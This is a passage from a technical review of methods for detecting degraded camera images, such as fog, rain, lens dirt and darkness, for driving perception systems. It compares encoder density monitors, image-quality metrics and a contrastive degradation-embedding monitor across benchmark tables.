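Keser and colleagues tested eight encoders from the CLIP family, five from DINO, four from DINOv2 and two from Grounding DINO. From Grounding DINO they used only the image encoder, a Swin Transformer network. They evaluated each encoder with both cosine scores, a one-class support vector machine (which fits a boundary around the normal data), a Gaussian mixture and a flow.

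The reference data for most tests were the training images of Cityscapes, which show streets in German cities, and the Cityscapes validation images served as normal test inputs. The shifted inputs came from several sources:

- **Synthetic degradation:** Cityscapes scenes with artificial fog at two densities, lens flare, or rain with drops on the lens.
- **Real conditions:** ACDC, a dataset of driving images in fog, rain and snow and at night, with a clear image of the same place for each one.
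- **Unfamiliar objects:** Lost and Found, which has real obstacles such as lost cargo on German roads, and Bravo-Synobj, which has artificial objects inserted into Cityscapes scenes.

For ACDC, the reference and normal images were ACDC's own clear images, so a monitor couldn't succeed merely by telling ACDC recordings apart from Cityscapes.

The table gives the flow's FPR95 for a selection of encoders. FPR95 here is the share of shifted images that the monitor wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of normal images, so lower is better.

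| Test | Grounding DINO Swin-B | CLIP RN50x64 | DINO ViT-B/8 | DINOv2 ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Synthetic lens flare | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Synthetic rain | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| ACDC fog | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| ACDC night | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| ACDC rain | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
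| ACDC snow | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Lost and Found | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Inserted objects | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Grounding DINO has the best overall results, but only with the flow. With cosine similarity to the mean instead, its AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.57 on light fog and from 0.99 to 0.61 on inserted objects. Part of Grounding DINO's advantage may come from the choice of layers. Keser and colleagues joined the outputs of its last three layers, and Becker and colleagues' result for YOLOv10 suggests that combining layers preserves more evidence of degradation than using the deepest layer alone.

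The monitor is weakest on real rain, where it accepts about 35% of the images, although it rejects all the synthetic rain images. The synthetic images have drops on the lens, while the real ones, from ACDC, mostly show wet roads and moisture left after the rain. The monitor therefore missed a subtler and possibly less harmful change.

Synthetic weather can also be easier to detect because it looks artificial. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) scored such images by their Mahalanobis distance in embedding space, with lower distances indicating more realism. In CLIP's space, images from two conventional image-processing libraries had average distances of 202 and 300, compared with 47 to 100 for images from four generative models. These figures don't transfer directly to Keser and colleagues' test, which used fog from a different process,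 but they are a reason to give more weight to the ACDC rows.

On three of the four ACDC tests, CLIP's RN50x64 does better than Grounding DINO, and it doesn't need a flow. On real rain, its average cosine similarity has an FPR95 of 0.17 and its one-class support vector machine has 0.14, both better than the flow's 0.22. The gap is larger at night for a smaller CLIP encoder, RN50x4, with an FPR95 of 0.07 for cosine similarity, 0.43 for the mixture and 0.34 for the flow. Keser and colleagues don't explain this reversal. One possibility is that darkness moves all the embeddings in roughly the same direction, which is easy to detect by comparing them with the mean, while the mixture and the flow, which have more parameters, fit accidental details of the clear images.

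DINOv2 does poorly on fog. Its largest version misses more than half of the densely fogged images and 83% of the lightly fogged ones. DINOv2's training data include both Cityscapes and ACDC, so lack of exposure to street scenes can't be the reason. Greater size doesn't help, since the smallest DINOv2 has an FPR95 of 0.24 on real fog, about half that of the largest.

The results for unfamiliar objects need some caution. Lost and Found comes from separate recordings, so a monitor may respond to the different streets as well as the obstacles. Inserted objects avoid that problem, but the software that adds them can leave traces that a monitor may also respond to.

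The best encoder, Grounding DINO's Swin-B, is also the slowest. It processed 16 full-resolution images per second on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 64 for CLIP's smallest ResNet. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only every nth frame or shrinking the images, but shrinking could remove the fine detail that distinguishes a sharp image from a blurred one.

### ImageNet features and GradNorm

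Keser and colleagues conclude that foundation models clearly outperform other encoders, but their results for fog are less clear. They ran the same density models on features from networks trained only on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of labelled photographs. They also tested seven existing methods that use signals from the monitored network. The table shows the AUROC for a selection of the methods compared.

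| Method | Dense fog | Synthetic rain | Lost and Found | Inserted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, mixture | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, mixture | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet Swin-B, flow | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-B, flow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GradNorm | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Entropy | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
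| Nearest neighbours | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

With a ResNet-50 and a Gaussian mixture, CLIP's broader training improved the detection of unfamiliar objects over ImageNet training, but ImageNet features worked better for fog and rain. With a Swin-B, Grounding DINO training outperformed ImageNet training on all four tests.

The two encoders are harder to compare when a flow estimates the density, because the reported results conflict. For CLIP's ResNet-50 on dense fog, the main results give an AUROC of 0.86, but the supplement gives 0.94. The ImageNet encoder's AUROC is 0.93, so which encoder does better depends on which CLIP value is right. The mixture has the same value in both places, so it is the safer basis for comparison.

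CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder detects dense fog better than its ResNet-50. With the mixture, FPR95 is 0.18 for ViT-B/16 and 0.47 for ResNet-50. The label "foundation model" is therefore little help in choosing an encoder for fog, and an engineer would have to test the candidates.

Some general training matters for these embeddings. Keser and colleagues trained four plain autoencoders on Cityscapes alone and used the compressed codes as embeddings. On synthetic rain, no density model reached an AUROC above 0.63 with these codes, while every network trained on ImageNet reached at least 0.97 with a flow.

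GradNorm uses the monitored network itself and comes close to the best result on fog and rain, so a method does not have to be independent of that network to detect fog. It compares the network's class probabilities with a uniform distribution and measures the size of the gradient that the difference produces in the weights. However, the other six methods that use the network reached at most 0.69 on dense fog, and GradNorm fell below chance on inserted objects.

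The monitored network in this comparison, DeepLabV3+, performs semantic segmentation, so its output is never empty. GradNorm may not succeed with an object detector that returns no boxes, unless the monitor computes the gradients from the scores of the discarded candidate boxes.

### Why an encoder can miss degradation

Training can push an encoder to ignore image quality. SimCLR, an image encoder from 2020, and the DINO family learned through view consistency. The training program makes two altered copies of a photograph by cropping, recolouring or blurring it, and adjusts the encoder until both copies have similar embeddings. An encoder that did this perfectly would give a blurred image the same embedding as the sharp original, and no density model could separate the two. CLIP's training instead matches images with texts. A caption such as "a man crossing the street" fits the sharp and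 the blurred photograph equally well, so this training does little to make CLIP encode the blur.

In practice, only some of the information is lost. In *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) applied 30 visible transformations to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, pixelation and changes of colour. They embedded the images with frozen encoders and trained a small network, called a probe, to identify the transformation from the embedding alone, with "unaltered" as a 31st possible answer. In a harder version, the probe had to sort transformations absent from its training data into ten categories, so guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

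| Encoder | What training rewards | Known transformations | Unseen kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | filling in hidden parts of an image | 97.7% | 94.7% |
| ALIGN | matching images with texts | 96.7% | 85.7% |
| CLIP | matching images with texts | 96.5% | 76.6% |
| Supervised | naming the main object | 94.1% | 61.1% |
| SimCLR | view consistency | 93.1% | 59.6% |

Even SimCLR's embeddings contain enough information to identify most transformations. The main gaps are in colour and brightness, and the probe labelled 45% of images with one particular hue shift as unaltered. The probe recognised Gaussian blur about as well with SimCLR as with other encoders, although SimCLR's training includes blurring.

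SimCLR's invariance to image transformations also depends on the layer. Its training compares embeddings after a final projection to 128 numbers, which users normally discard. A linear probe identified 88% of the transformations from the layer before the projection but only 72% from the projection's output. Much of the invariance therefore arises in the projection, where the training objective applies directly.

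Rashtchian and colleagues also found that encoders that retain information about transformations are no worse at recognising objects in transformed images. They conclude that robustness doesn't come from invariance. A good score on corrupted images therefore doesn't prove that an encoder has discarded information about the corruption.

Classifiers that use DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, are robust to several kinds of image degradation, but this doesn't show that the embedding itself hardly changes. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the model is the most robust to ImageNet-C corruptions among the encoders it compares. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) finds that a detector of AI-generated images using DINOv3 features stays almost as accurate under moderate blur, resizing, JPEG compression and noise. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection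 with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) attributes similar stability to invariances that DINOv3 learns from training for consistency across views and from rescaled and blurred training images. The embedding could still change in directions that these classifiers don't use.

More direct evidence comes from comparing the features themselves. *PixIE* (2026), a method for brightening dark photographs, measured the cosine similarity between features of normal and low-light images at several depths of DINOv3. Features from the deepest layer tested changed the least, so a monitor for darkness might do better with earlier layers. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), however, suggests that DINOv2's features are sensitive to blur. It generated images from the features of blurred pictures, and the images generated with DINOv2 improved sharply as the blur decreased. CLIP's features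 seemed to carry the same limited information at every level of blur. This experiment used features of image patches, though, while a monitor usually uses one embedding for the whole image.

None of these experiments tests a density monitor on DINOv3, so how well one would detect fog is unknown. Encoder developers' goals may also conflict with monitoring. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures how similar CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings remain under nine alterations, including fog, defocus and compression, and treats high similarity as a strength. But a density monitor will miss an alteration that leaves the embedding nearly unchanged.

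A density model may detect degradation poorly even when the embedding clearly contains evidence of it. A probe learns from labelled examples which directions indicate degradation, while a density model is fitted only to clean images and treats all directions alike. Suppose that an embedding has 768 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 over clean images, and that fog shifts just one of them by 3. A probe that used only this coordinate would separate foggy from clear images with an AUROC of 0.98. A Gaussian density score adds up the squared deviations of all 768 coordinates, so ordinary variation in the other 767 hides most of the shift and the AUROC is about 0.56.

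### When unfamiliar images get a high likelihood

A density score relies on the assumption that unfamiliar images are improbable under a model of the familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that this assumption can fail. They trained flows and other generative models on the pixels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Reducing an image's contrast also raised its likelihood.

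This error would be dangerous in a monitor because fog lowers contrast. A density model on pixels could rate frame C as more normal than frame A, so the warning would become less likely as the fog thickened.

A point can have high density without being typical. In a standard normal distribution with 768 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, where its logarithm is about 384 higher than at a typical sample. Yet nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 28 from the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. A featureless image whose embedding is near the centre therefore gets close to the best possible score, even though it is unlike every training image.

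Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2020 that flows trained on pixels mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, which is much the same in all natural images, and learn little about what an image shows. Flows trained on embeddings from a pretrained network separated familiar from unfamiliar datasets much better.

Using embeddings instead of pixels therefore removes a major cause of the problem, because the encoder replaces local pixel patterns with more general features. Scaling every embedding to unit length also prevents an image from getting a high density just because its embedding is short.

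The scores can still be reversed, giving an AUROC below the 0.5 expected by chance. In Keser and colleagues' tests on synthetic rain, the one-class support vector machine had an AUROC of 0.40 with DINO's ResNet-50, so it usually rated the rainy images as more normal than the clean ones. A flow on one set of autoencoder codes reached 0.42 on Lost and Found.

Density also depends on the coordinates the encoder uses to represent an image. Suppose that an embedding is a single number f between 0 and 1 with density p(f) = 2f, so that values near 0 look rare. Another encoder might output u = f², which contains the same information. The density of u is p(f) divided by the derivative du/df, or 2f/2f = 1 everywhere, so no value looks rarer than any other and a threshold on density can't flag anything. This is one reason the same flow can perform so differently on two encoders, even if both retain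 the evidence of fog.

Finally, an accurate density estimate doesn't distinguish poor image quality from unfamiliar content. When fitted to Cityscapes, the flow on the best Grounding DINO or CLIP encoders had an FPR95 of 0 on images from the Indian Driving Dataset, which Keser and colleagues also used to test filtering for segmentation. At that threshold, the monitor rejects essentially every Indian street scene, however sharp the image. An estimate of P_deg(x) should stay high for a clear image of an unfamiliar street, but a density score fitted to German cities drops for that image just as it does for fog.

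## Embeddings trained to register image degradation

Engineers can distinguish poor image quality from unfamiliar content by measuring quality directly, or by training an embedding that responds to quality and ignores content. The direct measures are older and require less computation, and one of them performs surprisingly well.

### Sharpness, exposure and naturalness

A common measure of sharpness compares each pixel with the average of its four neighbours and takes the variance of these differences over the image. Edges and textures produce large differences, and blur shrinks them. Exposure statistics count the almost black pixels and the almost white pixels separately, and glare raises the count of almost white ones.

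Both measures depend heavily on the scene. Bare tarmac can look like a blurred image, and a tunnel is dark even if the camera works well. Becker and colleagues tested two frequency statistics, the power in an image's high frequencies, which carry fine detail, and the average frequency weighted by power. Their score measures how far an image deviates from clean photographs in either direction, so it can detect both blur, which removes fine detail, and noise, which adds it. Even so, its AUROC on COCO images with mixed corruptions rose only from 56.6 at severity 1 to 67.9 at severity 5. Grey-level entropy did worse, scoring 54.6 and 59.7 at the same severities.

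BRISQUE removes some of the scene's influence. Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik (2012), in *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain*, first compare each pixel with its surroundings:

Î = (I − μ) / (σ + 1)

Here I is the pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness around it. In undistorted photographs, Î follows much the same bell-shaped distribution whatever the picture shows. Noise, blur and compression change the shape of this distribution, which Mittal and colleagues interpret as a loss of "naturalness". A regression model trained on people's ratings of distorted pictures then converts the shape into a quality score. NIQE, a related measure, uses no ratings. It fits a Gaussian model to similar statistics of undistorted photographs and scores a new image by its distance from that model.

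LIVE, the University of Texas laboratory that developed BRISQUE, considers it fast enough for real-time use. But MathWorks, which publishes an implementation, warns that an image must contain at least one of the distortions in the model's training data, and these may not include the distortion caused by a cracked lens.

Comparing pixels with their surroundings also makes some kinds of fog harder to detect. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 120, and its surroundings have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 19. Then Î = (120 − 100)/(19 + 1) = 1. A uniform haze that halves the contrast and brightens everything might change these three values to 150, 140 and 9.5, which gives Î = (150 − 140)/(9.5 + 1) = 0.95. In textured areas, BRISQUE should therefore respond much less to thin, even haze than to noise or blur.

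### ARNIQA and learned quality scores

Ratings take a lot of work to collect. KADID, a dataset of 10,125 distorted pictures, required about 300,000 of them. In *ARNIQA*, Agnolucci, Galteri and colleagues (2024) needed fewer ratings because they first trained a network to recognise distortions without any.

Agnolucci and colleagues distort two unrelated photographs in the same way and train the network to give both similar embeddings. Earlier methods used two crops of a single distorted photograph, which a network can match partly by their shared content. Each distortion is a random sequence of up to four operations, drawn from 24 operations in seven groups, including blur, noise and compression. Each operation has five strengths, which allows about 1.9 billion combinations. Mild strengths are chosen more often than severe ones because real pictures rarely become unrecognisable. The researchers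 then fit a linear formula to human ratings to turn the embedding into a quality score.

The embedding is much more useful for monitoring than the score. When Becker and colleagues used ARNIQA's score on their corrupted COCO images, the AUROC was 52.1 at severity 1 and 60.2 at severity 5. When they instead used the cosine distance between each image's embedding and the average embedding of clean COCO images, the AUROC rose to 73.6 and 85.7. The linear formula probably keeps only the differences that matter to human raters and discards other evidence of degradation.

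For QualiCLIP, a quality model built on CLIP, the score instead outperforms the embedding distance, at 72.5 versus 56.2 at severity 5. CLIP's embeddings mainly describe content, so the distance from an average clean image mostly reflects what a picture shows.

BRISQUE performs well in this comparison. At severity 1, its AUROC is about one point higher than the ARNIQA embedding's, but the embedding does better at every higher severity.

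### Quality for people and for detectors

Image quality scores designed for human viewers can be poor predictors of a detector's performance. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, degraded each of 10,000 photographs in 250 ways and ran 75 networks, including 20 object detectors, on the resulting images. They scored each degraded image by how closely the networks' output matched both the correct labels and the output for the original photograph.

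They then compared these scores with existing quality measures using rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For object detection, two models trained on human ratings had correlations of 0.45 and 0.46. Measures that compare a degraded image with its undamaged original reached at most 0.53, and they can't be used in a car, which has no undamaged original to compare with. A network trained on the detectors' responses reached 0.81. The comparison favours that network because it was trained on the same ten kinds of degradation, though on different photographs.

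*Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) notes that measures such as NIQE were not designed to predict detection performance. The tutorial *Embodied Multimedia* (2026) reports that perceptual measures correlate poorly with machine performance in a database of more than 2.25 million samples.

The mismatch arises partly because detectors depend most on the parts of an image that contain objects. Wang and colleagues degraded objects and backgrounds by different amounts. Performance fell gradually as the background got worse, but rapidly as the objects did. A single quality score for the whole image can't show whether haze covers the sky or a pedestrian.

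The detectors largely agreed about which images were bad. Wang and colleagues randomly divided the detectors into two groups and scored the images with each group, and the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.94 to 0.96. An image's usefulness to detectors therefore depends mostly on the image and the task, at least for the detectors and synthetic degradations tested.

### Classifiers for lens dirt and weather

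Dirt on the lens is a common problem for a car's surround-view cameras, which sit outside the body, unlike the front camera behind the windscreen. According to *SoilingNet* (2019), a dirt detector can trigger a cleaning system, make the car switch off or discount some of its perception algorithms, and help software choose a suitable image restoration method. The location of the dirt matters because the algorithms may still work on the clean parts of the image.

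*WoodScape* (2019), a dataset from fisheye cameras on cars, distinguishes opaque dirt such as mud and dust from transparent dirt such as water and ice. The distinction isn't always clear, since water often produces opaque patches too. A small baseline network had a precision of 84.5% on this task.

*TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates what share of each tile each kind of dirt covers. This works better than naming the main kind in each tile, because several kinds often occur together. It is also about ten times faster than equivalent pixel-by-pixel labelling, and the same network can detect objects. Since examples of dirty lenses are scarce, *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) proposes a generative network that adds artificial dirt to clean images for training.

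A weather classifier works similarly, but assigns labels such as "clear", "fog" or "rain". Its training labels often describe the weather rather than the state of the image. Becker and colleagues found that the images labelled "rainy" in BDD100K, a large driving dataset, include scenes with little more than a wet road. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to flag images that a detector may handle well. Dirt and weather classifiers also have no label for a failing sensor or heavy compression.

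### Building the degradation manifold

Becker and colleagues apply ARNIQA's style of training to features from the detector itself. They call the result a degradation manifold, an arrangement of embeddings in which an image's position depends on its degradation and not on its content. Their monitor computes a score in four steps:

1. Read the features at several depths of the detector's backbone. For YOLOv10-m, the main detector in their experiments, they use six layers, from the very first to the last.
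2. Reduce each layer's features to a single list of numbers by attention pooling, which averages over the positions in the image with learned weights.
3. Join the lists and pass them through a small network, the embedding head. Scale its output to length 1 to get the embedding z.
4. Compute the score S_deg(x) = 1 − z · μ, where μ is the prototype, an average of the embeddings of clean images.

Attention pooling helps detect local damage. Suppose a smear of dirt produces a response of 5 at 4 of 100 positions and 0 elsewhere. A plain average gives 0.2, which ordinary variation between scenes could easily hide. If half the learned weight falls on the four dirty positions, the weighted average is 2.5.

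The formula in step 4 is the cosine score that Keser and colleagues used with CLIP and DINOv2, so the improvement must come from the embedding. In the earlier example, normal variation in 767 coordinates hid most of the shift that fog caused in one other. If training shrank the standard deviation of those 767 coordinates from 1 to 0.1, the AUROC of the plain squared distance from the clean average would rise from about 0.56 to about 0.97.

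### The contrastive loss

Training needs no labels for the type or strength of degradation. For each example, the program draws a random sequence of operations, such as motion blur followed by compression, and applies it to two different photographs. If one shows a kitchen and the other a street, they have only the degradation in common. These two images form a positive pair, and the loss falls as their embeddings become more similar. The other images in the batch serve as negatives, whose embeddings should differ from the pair's.

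Most negatives are easy to tell apart from the positive pair, since heavy noise looks nothing like blur. Becker and colleagues so add hard negatives, which are rescaled copies of the same degraded images. The main text describes shrinking the images and enlarging them again, but the supplement describes cropping them to the central half and enlarging that. Either method removes fine detail but leaves much of the content unchanged, so the network must detect a small loss of fidelity to tell the copy from the original.

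For an image with embedding a and its partner with embedding b, the loss is

ℓ(a, b) = −log [ exp(cos(a, b)/t) / Σₙ exp(cos(a, n)/t) ]

The sum runs over the partner b and all the negatives. The temperature t controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar negatives. The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, when a is much more similar to b than to any of the negatives.

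Suppose t = 0.2 and a has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its partner, 0.6 with a hard negative and 0.2 with an easy one. The three exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, so the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. Lowering the similarity to the easy negative from 0.2 to 0 reduces the loss only to 0.33, while lowering the similarity to the hard negative from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces it to 0.09. Learning the fine distinctions therefore reduces the loss most.

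A training batch contains six sequences of operations. Each sequence produces two degraded images and two rescaled copies, for a total of 24 images per batch. The two degraded images form one positive pair and the two rescaled copies form another, so every image has one partner and 22 negatives.

The prototype is added halfway through the training. The program averages the embeddings of clean images and then updates the average as the network changes:

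μ ← αμ + (1 − α) z̄

where z̄ is the mean embedding of a new batch of clean images and α determines how slowly the prototype moves. The prototype doesn't affect the loss. The loss involves only degraded images, so nothing directly rewards the network for putting clean images close together. They probably end up close together because the network has learned to ignore content, which is the main difference between them.

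The supplement also specifies that the two images in a positive pair go through the same operations, with parameters such as blur width drawn separately for each image. Training therefore pulls together the embeddings of, for example, a slightly blurred image of a kitchen and a more strongly blurred image of a street, which could make the embedding less sensitive to how severe the degradation is.

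### Why the head runs beside the detector

Detection training rewards features that small changes in image quality leave alone, while the embedding head needs features that do change.

Becker and colleagues measured this conflict on a small subset of COCO that contains only people. When they retrained the YOLOv10-m backbone with the contrastive loss alone, detection accuracy dropped substantially. They then trained both tasks together by minimising

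L = L_det + λ L_deg

where L_det is the detection loss, L_deg the contrastive loss and λ a fixed weight. This recovered much of the accuracy, but the detector remained measurably worse than one trained only for detection.

In the main experiments, they therefore leave the detector unchanged and train the head as a separate branch that reads the detector's features. On their graphics card, the branch adds 0.67 milliseconds per image to the detector's 4.87 milliseconds, and it increases total processing time by about 4%.

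### Results on corrupted COCO images

The table compares the manifold with other representation-level monitors on clean and corrupted COCO images. The last two columns give the share of degraded images that each monitor misses when its threshold allows false alarms on 5% of clean images.

| Monitor | AUROC, severity 1 | AUROC, severity 3 | AUROC, severity 5 | Missed, severity 1 | Missed, severity 5 |
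|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation manifold | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 | 26% | 9% |
| ARNIQA embedding | 73.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 | 56% | 37% |
| Activation histograms | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.2 | 89% | 40% |
| GRAM | 63.9 | 77.8 | 85.9 | 84% | 46% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.9 | 72.1 | 78.9 | 83% | 66% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62.9 | 70.3 | 74.6 | 80% | 57% |
| Normalizing flow, early layers | 49.7 | 55.1 | 73.6 | 90% | 60% |

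The manifold has the best result in every column. The other three detectors that Becker and colleagues tried, YOLOv9, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, give similar values, between 83.9 and 87.6 at severity 1 and between 96.0 and 97.1 at severity 5. None of the detectors' output signals exceeded 78.

Catching nearly all mild degradation remains difficult. A threshold low enough to flag 95% of severity-1 images also flags 57% of clean ones. The threshold that flags 95% of severity-5 images flags only 9% of clean ones.

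Activation histograms, GRAM, nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance are general OOD scores that learn only from clean images. They measure different properties of YOLOv10-m's features:

- Activation histograms record how often each feature value occurs in an image and compare the result with clean images.
- GRAM records how strongly pairs of features respond together, which captures much of an image's texture.
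- The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the most similar clean images.
- The Mahalanobis distance is √((f − f̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − f̄)), the distance from the clean average f̄ after scaling each direction by its normal spread.

Histograms and GRAM do better at high severity, probably because the two distance methods average each feature over all positions before comparing. If a feature has the value 1 at four positions in a clean image, and noise changes these values to 0, 2, 0 and 2, the average is still 1 but the histogram is different.

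The weak result for the normalizing flow is harder to interpret. Becker and colleagues ran it on features from a ResNet, so it didn't use the same information as the other methods. They write that all the flows stay below 70 at severity 5, but their table has values up to 73.6.

### Which part of the training helps

Becker and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time and replaced the contrastive training with a simple classifier. The classifier uses the same features and degraded training images but learns only to label images as clean or degraded.

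| Monitor on YOLOv10-m features | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance, six layers, no training | 63.6 | 80.4 |
| Clean-or-degraded classifier | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| Manifold without hard negatives | 86.0 | 91.5 |
| Manifold on the last layer only | 81.9 | 92.8 |
| Manifold with plain averaging | 85.5 | 96.3 |
| Full manifold | 88.6 | 97.1 |

Most of the improvement comes simply from training the monitor on degraded images. At severity 1, the classifier gains 22 points over the untrained features, and the full manifold adds only another 3. An engineer who wants a simple monitor could therefore use the classifier alone.

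The hard negatives account for most of the manifold's remaining advantage at severity 5. Without them, it is only about one point better than the classifier. Becker and colleagues don't mention giving the classifier rescaled images, so the advantage could come from these extra examples rather than the contrastive loss. Training the classifier to label rescaled images as degraded too would show which is responsible.

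The last layer contains more evidence of degradation than the earlier results suggested. Its untrained features reached an AUROC of only 64.8 at severity 5, but a trained head raises this to 92.8. Detection training therefore leaves much of the evidence in the last layer, but a plain distance can't pick it out. Early layers are still useful, particularly for mild degradation, where using only the last layer lowers AUROC by 7 points.

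### Strong and weak points

The manifold's AUROC varies widely between corruptions, which the average over all of them does not show. The table gives the AUROC for some corruptions. The training is based on the ARNIQA set, and ImageNet-C's corruptions were used only for testing.

| Corruption | Set | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | ImageNet-C | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
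| Gaussian blur | ImageNet-C | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Fog | ImageNet-C | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Snow | ImageNet-C | 82.9 | 92.2 | 99.3 |
| Spatter on the lens | ImageNet-C | 55.0 | 87.0 | 99.9 |
| Brightness | ImageNet-C | 54.7 | 89.5 | 98.6 |
| Gaussian blur | ARNIQA | 48.2 | 85.2 | 99.9 |
| Darkening | ARNIQA | 48.9 | 50.0 | 98.1 |

The monitor detects noise, blur and compression from ImageNet-C almost perfectly, even at the lowest severity level. It detects darkening no better than chance until the highest level, although its training set included darkened images. Becker and colleagues suggest that the backbone may be fairly insensitive to some colour changes and blurs, and the same could apply to brightness. A missing alarm does little harm if the detector works equally well on darker images, but it might do a great deal of harm at night on an unlit road.

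The score is also an unreliable measure of severity. For most degradations in the ARNIQA set, the average distance from the prototype grows steadily from level 1 to level 5, but this holds for only 5 of 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C. For Gaussian noise, the order is nearly reversed (rank correlation −0.90), so images with stronger noise tend to be slightly closer to the clean prototype. An operator who raised τ to tolerate light noise could therefore also lose the alarms for heavy noise.

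### Other cameras and real weather

Becker and colleagues applied the monitor unchanged to five other datasets to test whether it had merely learned what COCO photographs look like.

| Dataset | Source | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | car | 94.2 | 97.2 | 98.5 |
| FLIR (visible light) | car | 82.8 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| DETRAC | traffic camera | 94.7 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
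| UAVDT | drone | 92.1 | 95.6 | 98.8 |
| VisDrone | drone | 83.7 | 92.1 | 96.8 |

Three of the five results at severity 1 are better than on COCO itself. COCO photographs come from many cameras, so even the clean ones vary in quality, while the images in a driving or traffic dataset are more uniform.

These tests compare clean and degraded images from the same dataset, so they do not show whether one threshold would work across datasets. If every KITTI image, clean or degraded, scored higher than every COCO image, the AUROCs could be the same, but a threshold set on COCO would be useless on KITTI. Becker and colleagues found evidence against such a shift when they pooled COCO with each of the other datasets and separated all the clean images from all the degraded ones. With UAVDT, the AUROC at severity 1 was 89.8, between the values for the two datasets on their own. Clean images from both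 therefore seem to have similar scores, whereas the density monitor rejected nearly every sharp Indian street scene.

Real bad weather is considerably harder for the monitor. Becker and colleagues tested this with clear and bad-weather images from three driving datasets, and trained the monitor both with and without ImageNet-C's synthetic weather.

| Dataset | Condition | Without synthetic weather | With synthetic weather |
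|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | heavy snow | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Seeing Through Fog | dense fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Seeing Through Fog | heavy rain | 78.8 | 86.7 |
| BDD100K | heavy rain | 65.0 | 88.5 |
| DSERT-RoLL | heavy snow | 85.3 | 95.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL | heavy rain | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL | dense fog | 91.0 | 97.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL | light snow | 51.3 | 81.0 |
| DSERT-RoLL | light rain | 60.3 | 77.6 |

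In heavy weather, the AUROC ranges from 64 to 91 without synthetic weather in training and from 72 to 97 with it. Synthetic weather helps in every row, adding 3 points for heavy snow in Seeing Through Fog and 24 for heavy rain in BDD100K. The largest gain in the table is 30 points, for light snow in DSERT-RoLL, although Becker and colleagues write that synthetic weather helps less in light weather than in heavy weather. Their claim fits the final values in DSERT-RoLL, which are lower for light weather.

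The monitor's performance depends as much on the dataset as on the weather. When the training data includes synthetic weather, it detects heavy snow with an AUROC of 95.3 on one dataset and 71.9 on another. The heavy-weather results may be somewhat optimistic, because Becker and colleagues removed ambiguous rain images from BDD100K and Seeing Through Fog by hand, including scenes with only wet roads, which a car would also encounter. As in any test on natural weather, the monitor may also be responding partly to changes in scene content.

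### Limits of the comparison

When trained without any fog, the monitor separates ImageNet-C's mildest artificial fog from clear images with an AUROC of 98.7, but its AUROC falls to 77.4 on real dense fog in Seeing Through Fog. This gap is the strongest reason for caution about the COCO results.

The training and test corruptions are also related. The ARNIQA set and ImageNet-C both contain Gaussian blur, motion blur, impulse noise, JPEG compression and pixelation, though generated by different programs and at different strengths. Becker and colleagues call the transfer "zero-shot" in the main text and, more accurately, "partial zero-shot" in the supplement. Fog, frost, snow and spatter have no direct counterpart in the ARNIQA set, and three of them are among the harder corruptions at level 1.

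The general OOD scores also used features from only three of YOLOv10-m's deeper levels, while the manifold used six layers, including the first. This difference matters because at severity 5 even the untrained cosine distance on six layers does better than both the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour score. The output signals came from Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and DETR, so the experiments don't show how well YOLOv10-m's own confidence would have done. Becker and colleagues report real-weather results only for the manifold, so it is unclear whether BRISQUE, ARNIQA or a CLIP-based monitor would do better there.

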